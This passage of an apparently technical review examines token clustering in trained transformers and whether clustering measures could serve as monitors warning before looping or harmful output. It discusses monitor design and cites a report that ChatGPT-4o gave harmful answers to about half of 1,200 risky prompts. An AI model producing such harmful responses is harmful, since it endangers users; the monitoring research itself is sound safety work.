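| Seven sets of word targets | 138 of 140 |

As depth rose from 40 to 120, the plateau grew from 32 to 110 units, while the final phase grew only from 5.3 to 7.6. Runs that started spread over the whole circle showed all three phases less reliably. Of 20 such runs, 13 settled in one well, and 11 of those 13 showed all three phases. Six runs stayed split between wells, and none of them showed all three phases.

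These runs support the three-phase pattern more than the theorem. The theorem requires weight decay, which most of the runs did not use. A turn of 89° also raises the energy gap by roughly Δ₀ or more, well above the Δ₀/4 the theorem allows.

The theorems cover only landscapes with two wells, and training changes only the feed-forward layers. The loss depends on the final tokens as a group, so unlike next-word prediction, it doesn't require the model to keep tokens at different positions distinct. Isobe and colleagues didn't measure any pretrained models. They note a resemblance to studies in which removing middle layers did little damage, but don't claim to explain those results.

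### What feed-forward layers do in trained models

In the turnpike model, feed-forward layers do almost nothing in the middle of the network. Maranzatto and colleagues compared the largest push that each feed-forward layer in real transformers could give any point on the sphere with an upper bound on attention's push. The feed-forward push exceeded that bound in several early layers of nanoGPT and in a few middle layers of Pythia-410M, where it rose again near the end. TinyLlama fits the turnpike model better, since its feed-forward push was small through much of the network and larger in only a few layers, including the last.

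Further experiments by Maranzatto and colleagues suggest that feed-forward layers dominate only in small regions, and the layers' push on tokens may be largest where no token goes. The group's theorem assumes a strong push almost everywhere, so it probably doesn't apply to these models.

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, measured the pushes at the tokens' actual positions. They compared the direction in which attention alone would turn a token with the direction in which the whole layer turned it. The average cosine was 0.59 in GPT-2 and 0.37 in Llama-3-8B. If the attention and feed-forward pushes were at right angles, feed-forward layers would be turning tokens about 1.4 times as strongly as attention in GPT-2 and 2.5 times in Llama-3-8B.

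The turning also matters for performance. Mudarisov and colleagues split each feed-forward output into a part along the token, which changes only its length, and a part at right angles, which turns it. Keeping only the turning part raised the language-modelling loss by 0.07 to 1.72, depending on the model, while keeping only the part along the token raised it by 7.2 to 13.0, nearly as much as removing the feed-forward output.

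They also measured the spread of the tokens' directions as 1 minus the squared length of the average direction. Attention often reduced this spread, and the feed-forward layer often increased it again within the same block. So in trained models, feed-forward layers seem to counteract clustering throughout the network, not just at the end.

### Regions that tokens cannot leave

Feed-forward layers can also create invariant regions. Mudarisov and colleagues model a feed-forward layer as a sum of neurons, each of which pushes along its own fixed direction. Take a cap of angular radius δ around neuron p's direction. If that neuron pushes inward at the edge more strongly than everything else pushes outward, no token can leave the cap. The condition is

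$$\alpha\, m_p \sin\delta > M_p + \alpha \sum_{q \neq p} C_{pq}.$$

Here α is the strength of the whole feed-forward layer, m_p is the weakest activation of neuron p on the edge, M_p is attention's largest push there, and C_pq is the largest activation of neuron q. For a 30° cap with M_p = 1 and a combined push of 0.5 from the other neurons, αm_p must exceed 3.

Two such regions would prevent collapse. If each holds half the tokens, and tokens in different regions are always at least 90° apart, the spread defined above cannot fall below 0.5.

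The proof considers a single token and replaces attention with V times that token. Maranzatto and colleagues show that attention can never push a token outward by more than ‖V‖, so replacing M_p with ‖V‖ extends the condition to any number of interacting tokens and any mask. The condition would still have to hold for the same cap at every layer, although each layer has its own weights.

Trained models may contain few such regions. Mudarisov and colleagues claim that the condition can hold, not that it typically does. They searched four GPT-2 and Pythia models for directions in which the combined push on a single token nearly vanished. Of 140 candidates, 116 attracted nearby tokens from some sides and repelled them on others, while only eight attracted tokens from all sides. These classifications are rough because the candidates are only approximate resting points.

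### Labels that keep tokens apart

Imaizumi, Koyama and colleagues (2026), in *Anti Mode-Collapse in Mean-Field Transformer via Auxiliary Variables*, give each token a fixed label that affects attention, such as its position in the text. For a rotary encoding with angle θᵢ at position i, the energy averages

$$\exp\big(\beta\,\langle x_i,\, R_{\theta_j - \theta_i}\, x_j\rangle\big)$$

over pairs of tokens, where R is a rotation. This energy can still only rise, but it no longer requires collapse. It reaches its maximum when the tokens coincide after each has been rotated by its own angle. Before those rotations, they can be spread around a circle.

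The ordinary interaction energy is misleading for this state. At β = 4, tokens spread evenly around a full circle have only 21% of the maximum ordinary energy, even though their position-aware energy cannot rise any further.

Fixed prefix tokens can also act as labels. Imaizumi and colleagues show that, with suitably designed interactions, the maximum can match any chosen distribution of tokens on the sphere.

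This model of rotary encoding also rotates the vectors that tokens pass to one another, while standard rotary encoding rotates only queries and keys. This difference explains why the result doesn't contradict the causal theorem, in which every token still converges to the first one under rotary encoding. The model also uses the same weights at every layer.

### Fine-tuning moves the clusters

Operators often fine-tune a model after its main training, commonly with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns small updates to the attention matrices. In *The Impact of LoRA on the Emergence of Clusters in Transformers*, Koubbi, Boussard and Hernandez (2024) study how such updates affect clusters in a model without normalization. They prove that if the change to the value matrix V is small enough, tokens first gather near the old clusters and only later move to new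 ones. In one simulation with 20 tokens, lowering one eigenvalue of V from 1 to 0.99 made little difference until about t = 10.5, when some tokens switched clusters.

When a small one-head transformer trained on modular addition was fine-tuned on subtraction with a small learning rate, its accuracy on addition fell gradually. Deeper versions were less stable.

A revised version extends the analysis to tokens on a sphere. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2026), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, assume that V equals QᵀK and is symmetric, and that all tokens start with a positive component along its top eigenvector. The cluster then moves to the top eigenvector of the updated matrix, provided that

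$$\mathrm{gap} + a > 2\lVert b\rVert + \lVert E\rVert.$$

The gap is λ₁ − λ₂. The update's effect along the old top direction is a, the sideways push it gives that direction is b, and its effect on the remaining directions is E.

A two-dimensional example shows why the gap matters. Suppose the original matrix is diagonal and the update adds 0.1 to each off-diagonal entry. If the original eigenvalues are 1 and 0.65, the top eigenvector turns by 15°. If they are 1 and 0.95, the condition fails and the eigenvector turns by 38°. In several of Koubbi and colleagues' experiments, larger shifts in the clusters coincided with worse performance on the original task. An operator who uses cluster directions for steering or monitoring should therefore measure them again after fine-tuning.

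### Consequences for monitoring and steering

With trained feed-forward layers, the energy can rise or fall. In the turnpike model, tokens leaving their cluster near the output indicate successful training, at least when the loss rewards leaving. Tokens that remain clustered at the last layer would be the worrying case. A monitor would therefore have to compare each layer's energy with the usual value for that layer.

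An invariant region is a better candidate, because training could in principle place one where an operator wants it. An operator could test the cap condition from the weights before deployment, using ‖V‖ to bound attention. With several heads, the bound is the sum of the norms of their value maps. That makes the test strict, so a real layer could easily fail it even if its tokens never left the cap.

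The last layers are the most promising place for a monitor. On the plateau, tokens from different prompts are in nearly the same cluster, so a monitor there would have little to distinguish them by. In the simulations, the final phase lasted only 5 to 8 units at every depth tested, or roughly the last five to eight layers if one layer counts as one unit.

The same reasoning applies to steering. With identity matrices, a push that turns a whole cluster lasts. With unequal eigenvalues, attention undoes even that push, so a late push should change the output more than an equally large early one. Trained feed-forward layers could reverse this by amplifying the early push. The turnpike model is not evidence against that possibility, because its middle feed-forward layers are nearly inactive.

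The final escape could serve as an early warning if it weakens from one generated token to the next before an answer goes wrong. An operator could test this by measuring how far each new token turns over the last few layers, then comparing healthy answers with the part of looping answers that comes before the loop. Isobe and colleagues' model describes a single pass through the layers, so it doesn't predict what this comparison would show.

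## Measurements of clustering inside trained models

### The ALBERT histograms

Geshkovski and colleagues ran one paragraph from a random Wikipedia article through the trained transformer ALBERT XLarge v2 and plotted histograms of the cosines between all pairs of tokens at several layers. In later layers, more pairs have a cosine near 1. They and Rigollet both offer these histograms as their evidence that tokens cluster in trained transformers.

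Some of those layers lie beyond the depth at which Google trained the model. The XLarge version of *ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) has 24 layers that all share the same weights, so anyone can apply the layer another 24 times to get a layer 48. Geshkovski and colleagues say that they added layers, but Rigollet's reprint shows layers 0, 5, 30 and 48 without mentioning that the last two are past the trained depth. The histograms therefore show some clustering in the trained model, at layer 24, while the stronger clustering at layer 48 comes from running ALBERT at twice its trained depth.

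Geshkovski and colleagues also give XLarge's width as 4,096 dimensions, but that is the width of the larger XXLarge version, and XLarge has 2,048. The argument that XLarge's tokens probably start in a shared hemisphere still holds with 2,048 dimensions, because Lan and colleagues limited inputs to 512 tokens.

ALBERT resembles the idealized model more than most transformers do, since it has no causal mask and uses the same weights at every layer. But when Lan and colleagues compared the input and output of each layer in ALBERT-large, they found the vectors "oscillating rather than converging" over 24 layers. In the idealized model with identity matrices, the tokens always converge to fixed positions. ALBERT's tokens could still cluster while oscillating if they move as a group.

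### Eight models and nine texts

A broader set of measurements appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2026. The series opens with *Part 1*, subtitled "Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?", and a July revision changed some of its results. The experiments cover four sizes of GPT-2, two of ALBERT and two of BERT. Eight of the nine prompts are real texts of about 23 to 512 tokens, including a Wikipedia article, French prose, Python code and LaTeX. The ninth is a repeated full stop. The controls are GPT-2 Large and ALBERT base with random weights.

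The simplest measure is the share of token pairs with a cosine above 0.9. If half the tokens form one tight group and the rest are scattered, the share is about 0.25. *Part 1* reports these values:

| Model | Share of pairs above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Up to 0.87–0.97 |
| GPT-2 Large and XL | 0.01–0.16 |
| GPT-2 Large, random weights | About 0.75 |
| ALBERT base, 12 layers as trained | About 0 |
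| ALBERT base, run for longer | About 1 |
| ALBERT XLarge, up to 48 layers | Below 0.30 |
| ALBERT base, random weights | 1 by about layer 3 |

Trained ALBERT base collapses at around 24 layers, which is past its trained depth. According to the revision, its vectors then decode to one or two words, repeated. ALBERT XLarge, the model in the histograms, has not collapsed by layer 48.

*Part 1* concludes that the architecture tends toward collapse and that training counteracts this tendency. The ALBERT comparison supports this conclusion well. The GPT-2 comparison is less convincing. Trained GPT-2 Large has far fewer close pairs than its random counterpart, but trained GPT-2 small has more than either, and there is no random version of GPT-2 small for comparison.

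Early training apparently pushes tokens toward collapse before later training separates them. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) measured the average cosine between tokens early in the training of Pythia and OLMo-2 models. In the Pythia models, the average started at 0.4 to 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600.

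### Many small clusters

The series uses HDBSCAN to count groups of tokens, because a high share of close pairs doesn't show how many groups there are. This algorithm looks for dense regions without fixing the number of groups in advance. It links tokens that are close relative to their local density, varies the density threshold, and keeps the groups that persist over the widest range of thresholds. It labels the remaining tokens as noise.

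In the revision, about half the tokens belong to a cluster, and trained models have around 50 clusters. A text of 450 tokens therefore has four or five tokens per cluster on average. In the simulations of the idealized model, by contrast, a handful of clusters hold nearly all the tokens.

These counts are weak evidence for metastable clusters. The algorithm accepted any group of two or more tokens, so even a pair of nearby words counts as a cluster. Models with random weights have about 35 clusters, and the share of tokens in clusters does not clearly separate trained from random weights. The counts are similar across trained models, but this may come largely from the texts, which were the same for all the models. The revision raises the possibility that the similarity reflects something universal.

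*Part 1* also tracks nearest neighbours and calls most of the stable groups semantic. It defines a group as semantic if its members are different strings, and does not test whether they are related in meaning.

### How long the clusters last

To compare whole layers, the series uses centred kernel alignment (CKA). If X and Y hold the normalized tokens at two layers, with the average token subtracted from each, then

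$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where the subscript F means the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the pattern of similarities between tokens is unchanged, even if the whole cloud has rotated.

Consecutive layers have values close to 1 in every model. The series presents this as a sign that clusters persist, but residual connections would produce such values even if the tokens didn't form clusters. If each layer changes the vectors only a little, the similarities hardly change.

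Tracking individual clusters is a more direct test. *Part 1* matches the clusters in one layer to those in the next by the tokens they share. For ALBERT base on the Wikipedia text, run to 48 layers, it found about 287 clusters, which lasted around five layers on average and 27 at most. There were about 57 mergers, mostly in the early layers. Although some clusters last much longer than average, a typical lifetime of five layers is hardly the exponentially long plateau described in the theorems. Three quarters of the 48 layers are also beyond the model's trained depth.

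*Part 1* tried to compare how long clusters take to form with how long they last, but does not report the ratio. Its plateau detector identifies layers where the share of close pairs stays constant. That share also stays constant in a fully collapsed model, which therefore appears to have a very long plateau.

The post also claims to have falsified the single-cluster theorem. ALBERT XLarge has more dimensions than ALBERT base but collapses more slowly, and *Part 1* says the theorem predicts the opposite. The theorem doesn't give a speed, so this result can't contradict it. The post's explanation is that collapse is faster when the value matrix has a larger spectral radius (the size of its largest eigenvalue). This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a few models that differ in many other ways.

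### The energy falls

The clearest result is that the interaction energy fell by more than 0.1% in at least one layer of every trained model, on every prompt and at every β tested. *Part 1* computes this energy from normalized vectors and does not count smaller drops. According to the post, the energy still rose overall between the first and last layers.

For GPT-2 Large, by contrast, the revision shows the energy declining through most of the network and tokens drawing together again only near the output. This is roughly the reverse of the turnpike model, in which tokens gather early and separate near the output.

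The two versions also report different results for random weights. In the revision, energy rises steadily in both random models. In *Part 1*, energy rises steadily in random ALBERT only at β = 0.1 and β = 1, and in random GPT-2 Large it does not rise steadily on most prompts. A random value matrix doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions, so neither result would contradict the theory.

*Part 1* attributes the falls in trained models to value matrices that push some tokens apart. The causal mask in GPT-2 could also cause them, as could feed-forward layers that spread tokens out again. Measuring the energy after attention and again after the feed-forward layer would help separate these causes, but the series measured it only after whole layers.

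Whatever the cause, the energy is not an invariant of these trained models, so an operator can't treat a fall in energy alone as a warning sign.

### Why the two sets of effective ranks disagree

Effective rank measures how many directions a set of tokens uses. Let σ₁, σ₂ and so on be the singular values of the matrix of token vectors, which measure how much of the cloud lies along each of its main directions. Then

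$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_l \sigma_l}.$$

If all tokens point the same way, the effective rank is 1. *Part 1* reports an effective rank of about 1.6 for GPT-2 small and 5 to 55 for GPT-2 Large. In the revision, trained models use about 250 directions. An operator would therefore conclude that GPT-2 small had collapsed from the 1.6 figure, but not from the revision.

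The code in *Part 1* computes these ranks from raw vectors, without dividing each token by its length. One very long token can then dominate the result. Suppose that 450 tokens are all at right angles to one another, which is the opposite of collapse, and that all but the first have length 1:

| Length of first token | Effective rank of raw vectors | The same with squared singular values |
|---|---|---|
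| 1 | 450 | 450 |
| 10 | 437 | 237 |
| 100 | 237 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

With normalized vectors, the effective rank is 450 in every row.

Normalization is therefore the most likely explanation for the gap, although the revision doesn't state which vectors it used. This explanation fits the results across models. ALBERT normalizes tokens after each step, so the choice of vectors should matter little there, and both versions find that random ALBERT base collapses to fewer than two directions. GPT-2 lets token lengths grow, and the large disagreement is in its results. A change of formula may also have contributed. *Part 1* describes both the squared and unsquared formulas and states that its numbers come from the unsquared one.

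Tokens can still be strongly clustered when the normalized rank is 250. If 450 tokens all have a cosine of 0.95 with one another, the unsquared formula gives about 250, because the many small singular values, which come from differences between tokens, add up to more than the one large value from their shared direction. Squaring the singular values gives 1.7 for the same tokens.

The rank also can't exceed the number of tokens, and most of the prompts have 300 to 512 tokens. This limit may be why models of very different widths have similar ranks, a result the revision calls very strange.

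### How a few huge entries mimic collapse

Dividing by length removes the effect of one long token, but another distortion remains. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, recount that researchers found a few coordinates with extremely large values in GPT-2 in 2021. Suppose that tokens have 768 coordinates, as in GPT-2 small. Let 767 of them be random with a typical size of 1, and let the last one equal 100 in every token. The cosine between any two tokens is then about

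$$\frac{100^2}{100^2 + 767} = 0.93.$$

Every pair of tokens counts as close, although the tokens have nothing in common in 767 of 768 coordinates. This might explain part of the high share in GPT-2 small, but *Part 1* didn't test this.

Such a shared component has less effect on attention than the cosine suggests. Write each token as a common vector m plus its own remainder rⱼ. The score that token i gives token j is then

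$$\langle Qx_i, Km\rangle + \langle Qx_i, Kr_j\rangle.$$

The first term is the same for every j, so it cancels in the softmax. The attention weights depend on the remainders, which may be well spread out.

Subtracting the average token before computing cosines removes the component that all tokens share. It can also hide a real collapse, because the tiny differences between merged tokens look large once the average is gone. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore reports the concentration of directions both with and without subtracting the average. An operator who tracks cosines should also compute them both ways.

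### Attention sinks

The long first-token vector in the example above is realistic. Many models give one token, usually the first, a vector hundreds or thousands of times as long as the others. These outliers are called massive activations, and they occur together with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention despite carrying little meaning.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, measured both in six models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, on about 7,500 school mathematics problems. When the length of the first token's vector jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, the entropy of the squared singular values fell below 0.5 bits and attention to that token rose sharply. In each model, this happened at the same layer whatever the input, for instance layer 5 in Pythia 410M.

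They also proved that the long token must make the whole matrix look collapsed. Let M be the squared length of the first token, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and α the part of R that lies along the first token's direction, as a fraction. The largest singular value then satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2 \geq M + \alpha R.$$

The proof measures how much of each token lies along the first one. The first token contributes M and the others contribute αR. The largest singular value corresponds to the direction along which the tokens' combined contribution is largest. If M is a million and R is 449, that direction accounts for more than 99.9% of M + R, even when every other token is at right angles to the first.

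Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause in Llama 3 8B by deleting the first feed-forward layer's output for the first token only. The entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared.

Sinks also don't fit the particle model's assumption that the more attention a token receives, the more strongly it pulls other tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe sink tokens as having values close to zero, so a head that attends to one adds almost nothing to the attending token's representation. Other tokens therefore attend heavily to the first token without moving toward it.

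This undermines the total attention weight that tokens give to other groups as a candidate monitor. In a model with sinks, that weight would be high for nearly every token even when the groups exert almost no pull on one another. A monitor would therefore have to multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector it applies to. The revision reports that in GPT-2 Large, tokens outside clusters receive almost 90% of the attention from about layer 7 onward, although they make up only about half of the text. A sink among these tokens could explain the difference.

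Attention sinks give some support to the idea of a fixed reference point. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector becomes very long at layer 7. Shi and colleagues found that its direction then stays nearly the same across layers and inputs, even though this model doesn't begin its input with a special marker. The causal theorem also has a fixed first token, but it assumes that the value matrix is the identity. The vector's length is a simpler explanation here, since long vectors turn slowly in a pre-LN model.

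Shi and colleagues also tried to weaken this direction by masking some coordinates before attention. Without further training, the masking raised a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's scores from 53.8 to 54.3 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and from 86.7 to 87.5 on science questions.

### Current open models

In newer models, the input vectors for most pairs of vocabulary entries are nearly at right angles, which is close to the right-angle start of the equiangular model. *LLaCO* (2026) surveyed these vectors in several pretrained models. The mean cosine between two entries was 0.016 to 0.030, and about 95% or more of the pairs had a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. Actual texts depart from this starting condition because words recur, and two copies of a word begin as the same vector unless the model adds position information to it.

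Results for later layers depend on the measure. The raw entropies of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues show compression in the middle layers, from roughly 20% to 85% of the depth, and this compression ends as the lengths of the token vectors even out. *ShiftRAG* (2026) instead found signs of collapse in the late layers of Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, where effective rank tended to fall and the covariance between tokens tended to rise. These signs were generally stronger in models also trained for document retrieval. Covariance grows with the length of the vectors as well as with their similarity, so a rise in covariance does not by itself show clustering.

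For GPT-2 and Llama models, the widely used Transformers library applies the model's final normalization, including its learned factors, before returning the last layer's vectors. A sudden change at the last layer could come from that step, so late-layer results need to be checked for it.

There is little evidence for groups, as opposed to overall similarity. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) found that some tokens in GPT-2 Medium have a cosine similarity of 1 with one another, while other tokens stay apart. The paper calls this partial rank collapse, and it resembles a cluster. *OrthoRank* (2025) tracks the cosine similarity between the first token and later ones through the layers of five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The causal theorem is about this same quantity, but the paper uses it to select tokens and reduce computation,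 not to test the theorem.

None of these measurements on current open models tests a prediction of the clustering theory. A test could check whether the closest pair of clusters merges first, or whether clusters last longer in layers with sharper attention. Either would require estimating β for each layer, and even *Part 1* notes only that attention tends to sharpen with depth.

### Whether clustering tracks behaviour

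*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* comes close to linking collapse with a failure, because the early Pythia and OLMo-2 checkpoints with very high cosines also tended to generate repetitive text. But the cosines come from eight tokens the model had just generated. If those tokens are all the same word, their vectors will be similar for that reason alone, so the repetition may cause the high cosines.

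*The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the mean-field theory and estimates how many dimensions the cloud of prompt tokens occupies at each layer. The estimate peaks in early to middle layers, and the peak is higher when the prompt's words are shuffled. The paper reports that these estimates are useful safety signals before the model writes anything. However, they describe the shape of the whole cloud, and the clustering theorems don't predict which shapes should be unsafe.

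*Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) separates structured reasoning from repetitive output in GPT-2 Medium with an index that includes "metastability". In that paper, the term comes from neuroscience and refers to how activity is coordinated over time, not to token clusters, so the result is not evidence for or against clustering.

Other studies suggest that similarity between vectors is not necessarily a fault. *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (2026) examined the vectors that feed graphs into a language model and found cosin similarities of 0.985 to 0.998 between vectors for different inputs. On one task, the system with a cosine of 0.997 scored 85.6, while the one with 0.985 scored 78.9. In *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, scores on the target task rose while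 effective rank fell, although later tasks then became harder to learn. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) found that smoothing token vectors can improve a model.

None of these studies shows that a cluster forming, lasting or merging makes a wanted or unwanted answer more likely, so they give an operator who sees two clusters merge at layer 20 no evidence on whether to intervene.

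### Candidate invariants and the evidence for them

| Candidate | Guarantee under idealized assumptions | Evidence from trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction energy | Never falls | Falls at least once in every trained model in *Part 1* |
| Shared hemisphere | Tokens never leave it | No direct test in these studies |
| Low attention weight on other groups | Groups stay apart for a known time | No direct test; attention sinks inflate the weight |
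| Fixed first token | Never moves if V is the identity | Nearly fixed after layer 7 in Qwen3-4B, probably because of its length |
| Convergence to the first token | Almost certain if V is the identity | Appears when GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo run in a loop, well past their normal depth |
| Pairwise quantity of Pham and colleagues | Never falls if A is symmetric | No direct test; a causal mask breaks the proof |
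| Caps around feed-forward directions | Tokens never leave them | Only 8 of 140 candidate resting points in GPT-2 and Pythia attracted tokens from all sides |

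## Tests of formulas and monitors that warn before a failure

The measurements so far track tokens through the layers in a single forward pass, but a warning has to be based on something that changes from one generated token to the next.

### Generation as a dynamical system

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so generation involves no chance. A model that decodes this way and reads only a fixed number of recent tokens must end in a cycle, because there are finitely many texts of that length and each always has the same continuation. The cycle could be very long, but the loops that operators see are short. A cycle that many different starting texts lead to is an attractor.

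There are many such attractors. Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, generated texts with the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and looked for periodic patterns in the sequence of nouns, verbs and other word classes. At low sampling temperature, where the model rarely picks improbable tokens, the number of peaks in the frequency spectrum grew in proportion to text length. This suggests that the variety of loops grows with text length, so a monitor that checks only for a fixed list of loops would miss others.

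Loops also don't need strong attraction between tokens in depth time. In *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, Huo and Johnson (2026) ran GPT-2 on 360 prompts with greedy decoding and made every token in one chosen layer attend only to itself. This often reduced the output to a single repeated token in layers where attention is normally spread over many tokens, but changed the loops much less in layers where attention is already concentrated. In the particle picture, the change switches off the attraction between tokens in that layer, yet the model repeated itself more. Any serious damage to a layer might have the same effect, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that repetition is just excessive clustering.

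### A tipping formula from one attention head

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, derive a formula for when output turns from good to bad. They represent each kind of content with one vector, using A for a neutral prompt, B for desirable output, D for undesirable output and C for anything else. A single attention head averages the vectors in the context, and the next output is whichever of B and D has the larger inner product with that average.

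Suppose the context holds prompt items P₁, P₂ and so on, followed by n copies of B. The last token is a B, so B supplies the query, and the average is

$$c = \frac{1}{Z}\Big(\sum_i e^{P_i\cdot B/T}\,P_i + n\,e^{B\cdot B/T}\,B\Big),$$

where T is an effective temperature, the inverse of β. The output tips to D once c·D exceeds c·B. Z is positive, so it drops out of the comparison, and solving for n gives

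$$n^* = \frac{\sum_i (P_i\cdot B - P_i\cdot D)\,e^{P_i\cdot B/T}}{(B\cdot D - B\cdot B)\,e^{B\cdot B/T}},$$

rounded up to the next whole number. The numerator measures how strongly the prompt favours B. The denominator measures how much each new B pushes the output toward D. If both are positive, the output tips after a run of good content. If only the numerator is negative, it tips at once. If the denominator is negative, each B makes another B more likely, and good output can continue indefinitely.

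A delayed tip therefore requires B·D to exceed B·B, which is possible only if D is longer than B. The clustering theory removes differences in length because its self-attention dynamics keep every vector on the unit sphere. There, B·B equals 1 and no inner product can be larger, so a growing run of good content could never cause a tip.

In Johnson and Huo's example, A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0), D = (0.9, 0.5), and the context is ACCA. With T = 1, each new B adds 0.08 × e^0.64 = 0.152 to the push toward D. If C = (0.2, 0.2), which leans toward D, the numerator is

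$$2(0.11)e^{0.32} - 2(0.12)e^{0.16} = 0.021,$$

so n* is 0.14, which rounds up to 1. If C = (−0.2, −0.2), the C terms change sign, the numerator is 0.507 and n* is 3.34, which rounds up to 4. Without the two Cs, the tip would come after 2. Following the head step by step gives the margin by which B beats D:

| B outputs so far | Margin, C toward D | Margin, C away from D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.114 |
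| 1 | −0.019 (tips) | 0.056 |
| 2 | | 0.025 |
| 3 | | 0.005 |
| 4 | | −0.008 (tips) |

The forecast is sensitive to T, which Johnson and Huo tie to the square root of the head dimension. For GPT-2 that square root is 8, and at T = 8 the same vectors give an immediate tip in one case and a tip after 6 outputs in the other. The formula also sums over the prompt items, so their order doesn't affect the forecast, although Johnson and Huo's GPT-2 conversations suggest that order matters.

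### What more layers do to the tip

Huo and Johnson extend the calculation to any number of layers, with identity value matrices, no normalization and no feed-forward networks. The first token is A and all the others are B. Every vector is then a mixture of A and B at every depth. If s is the share of A in the newest token's vector, the output tips when s falls to

$$s^* = \frac{B\cdot(D-B)}{(A-B)\cdot(B-D)}.$$

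With the vectors above, the threshold is 0.08/0.19, or 42%. As the model writes more B content, the prompt's share of each new vector shrinks, and D wins once it falls below 42%.

Each extra layer mixes more of A into every token, which delays the tip. If attention stays evenly spread, the delay grows without limit as layers are added. The theorem that every token converges to the first one under a causal mask describes the same process. In this model, clustering around the prompt protects the answer when the prompt favours good content, so an operator would be wrong to treat that clustering as a danger sign.

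### The evidence for the formula

In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, the forerunner of this work, Johnson and Huo (2025) predicted a tip after ten outputs, and a numerical run of the attention head gave exactly ten. This checks the algebra for one head, but it does not test whether a trained model with many heads behaves like one head.

Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six GPT-2, Pythia and OPT models with 124 to 410 million parameters. For each kind of content, they averaged the penultimate-layer vectors of six phrases. Three prompts per model gave 18 cases, not counting controls. The formula correctly classified the tip as immediate or delayed in 16 of them, while always predicting an immediate tip would have been right in 13.

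The formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, three more than that simple rule. Johnson and Huo compare this result with a coin toss, which gives a p-value of 0.0007. A method that is right 72% of the time, like the simple rule, would get 16 or more right about 9% of the time. The cases also aren't independent, since they share three prompts and the models come from three families. Only five cases can show whether the formula can warn before a tip, because in the other 13 the tip was immediate and left no time for a warning.

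Johnson and Huo's token-level outcome measure also favours the formula, because both use the same inner products. The "observed" tip is the first token at which the text's inner product with D reaches its inner product with B. As a more independent check, an AI model and human readers labelled 704 generated sentences by meaning, with identical results. The token and sentence measures agreed in 16 of the 18 cases on whether undesirable content appeared. Both disagreements involved negation. "The Earth is not flat" has a vector close to those of the flat-Earth phrases, although it means the opposite.

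The forecast could depend heavily on the choice of phrases. When Johnson and Huo resampled their six phrases, the confidence intervals included zero for many combinations of model and prompt. Vector length could also affect the forecast, because the method uses raw inner products, whose differences are typically 10 to 100 times larger than the differences in cosine. In models with attention sinks, the first token's vector is far longer than the rest, so the average over a phrase is roughly that one vector divided by the number of tokens. A four-token phrase's average is then about 25% longer than a five-token phrase's. If this happened here, the forecast would depend largely on which category has the shorter phrases. All six models agreed on the direction for the flat-Earth and vaccine prompts, but phrase length could also explain that agreement, since they all received the same phrases.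 Repeating the test without the first token would show whether it does.

For larger models, Johnson and Huo use a 2025 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which sent 60 risky prompts to ChatGPT-4o 20 times each and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. They point to four patterns that fit the formula, such as differences between topics and harm that escalates once it starts. Without the model's internal vectors or the full transcripts, however, they could not compute n* for any conversation. They also matched the patterns to the formula after the results were known, and most theories of harmful output would also predict differences between topics.

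Huo and Johnson's later test adds Pythia-12B, a much larger model, and reports 19 correct out of 21 cases. Only three of the 21 cases come from Pythia-12B. The observed tip again comes from the hidden vectors.

### A model that switches between regimes

A different approach fits a statistical model to the path of a language model's internal state. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, record the final-layer vector h at the end of each sentence and describe its motion by

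$$h_{t+1} = h_t + V\big(M_z V^\top h_t + b_z\big) + \varepsilon_t.$$

V keeps 40 directions out of thousands, and ε is random noise. The label z is a hidden regime, such as "factual" or "misinformed". Each regime has its own matrix M and offset b, and a table gives the probability of switching from one regime to another between sentences. This model, called a switching linear dynamical system, follows one vector per sentence. It includes no interaction between tokens, so it uses terms from physics but not the clustering theory.

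Carson and Reisizadeh applied it to Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B-IT on twelve misinformation themes. They collected about 3,000 reasoning paths, each roughly 50 sentences long, with misleading prompts inserted at set points. At each step they asked the model whether the false claim was true and recorded a belief score, the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false". Most paths ended with a score near 0 or 1. In some, the score stayed low at first and then rose abruptly.

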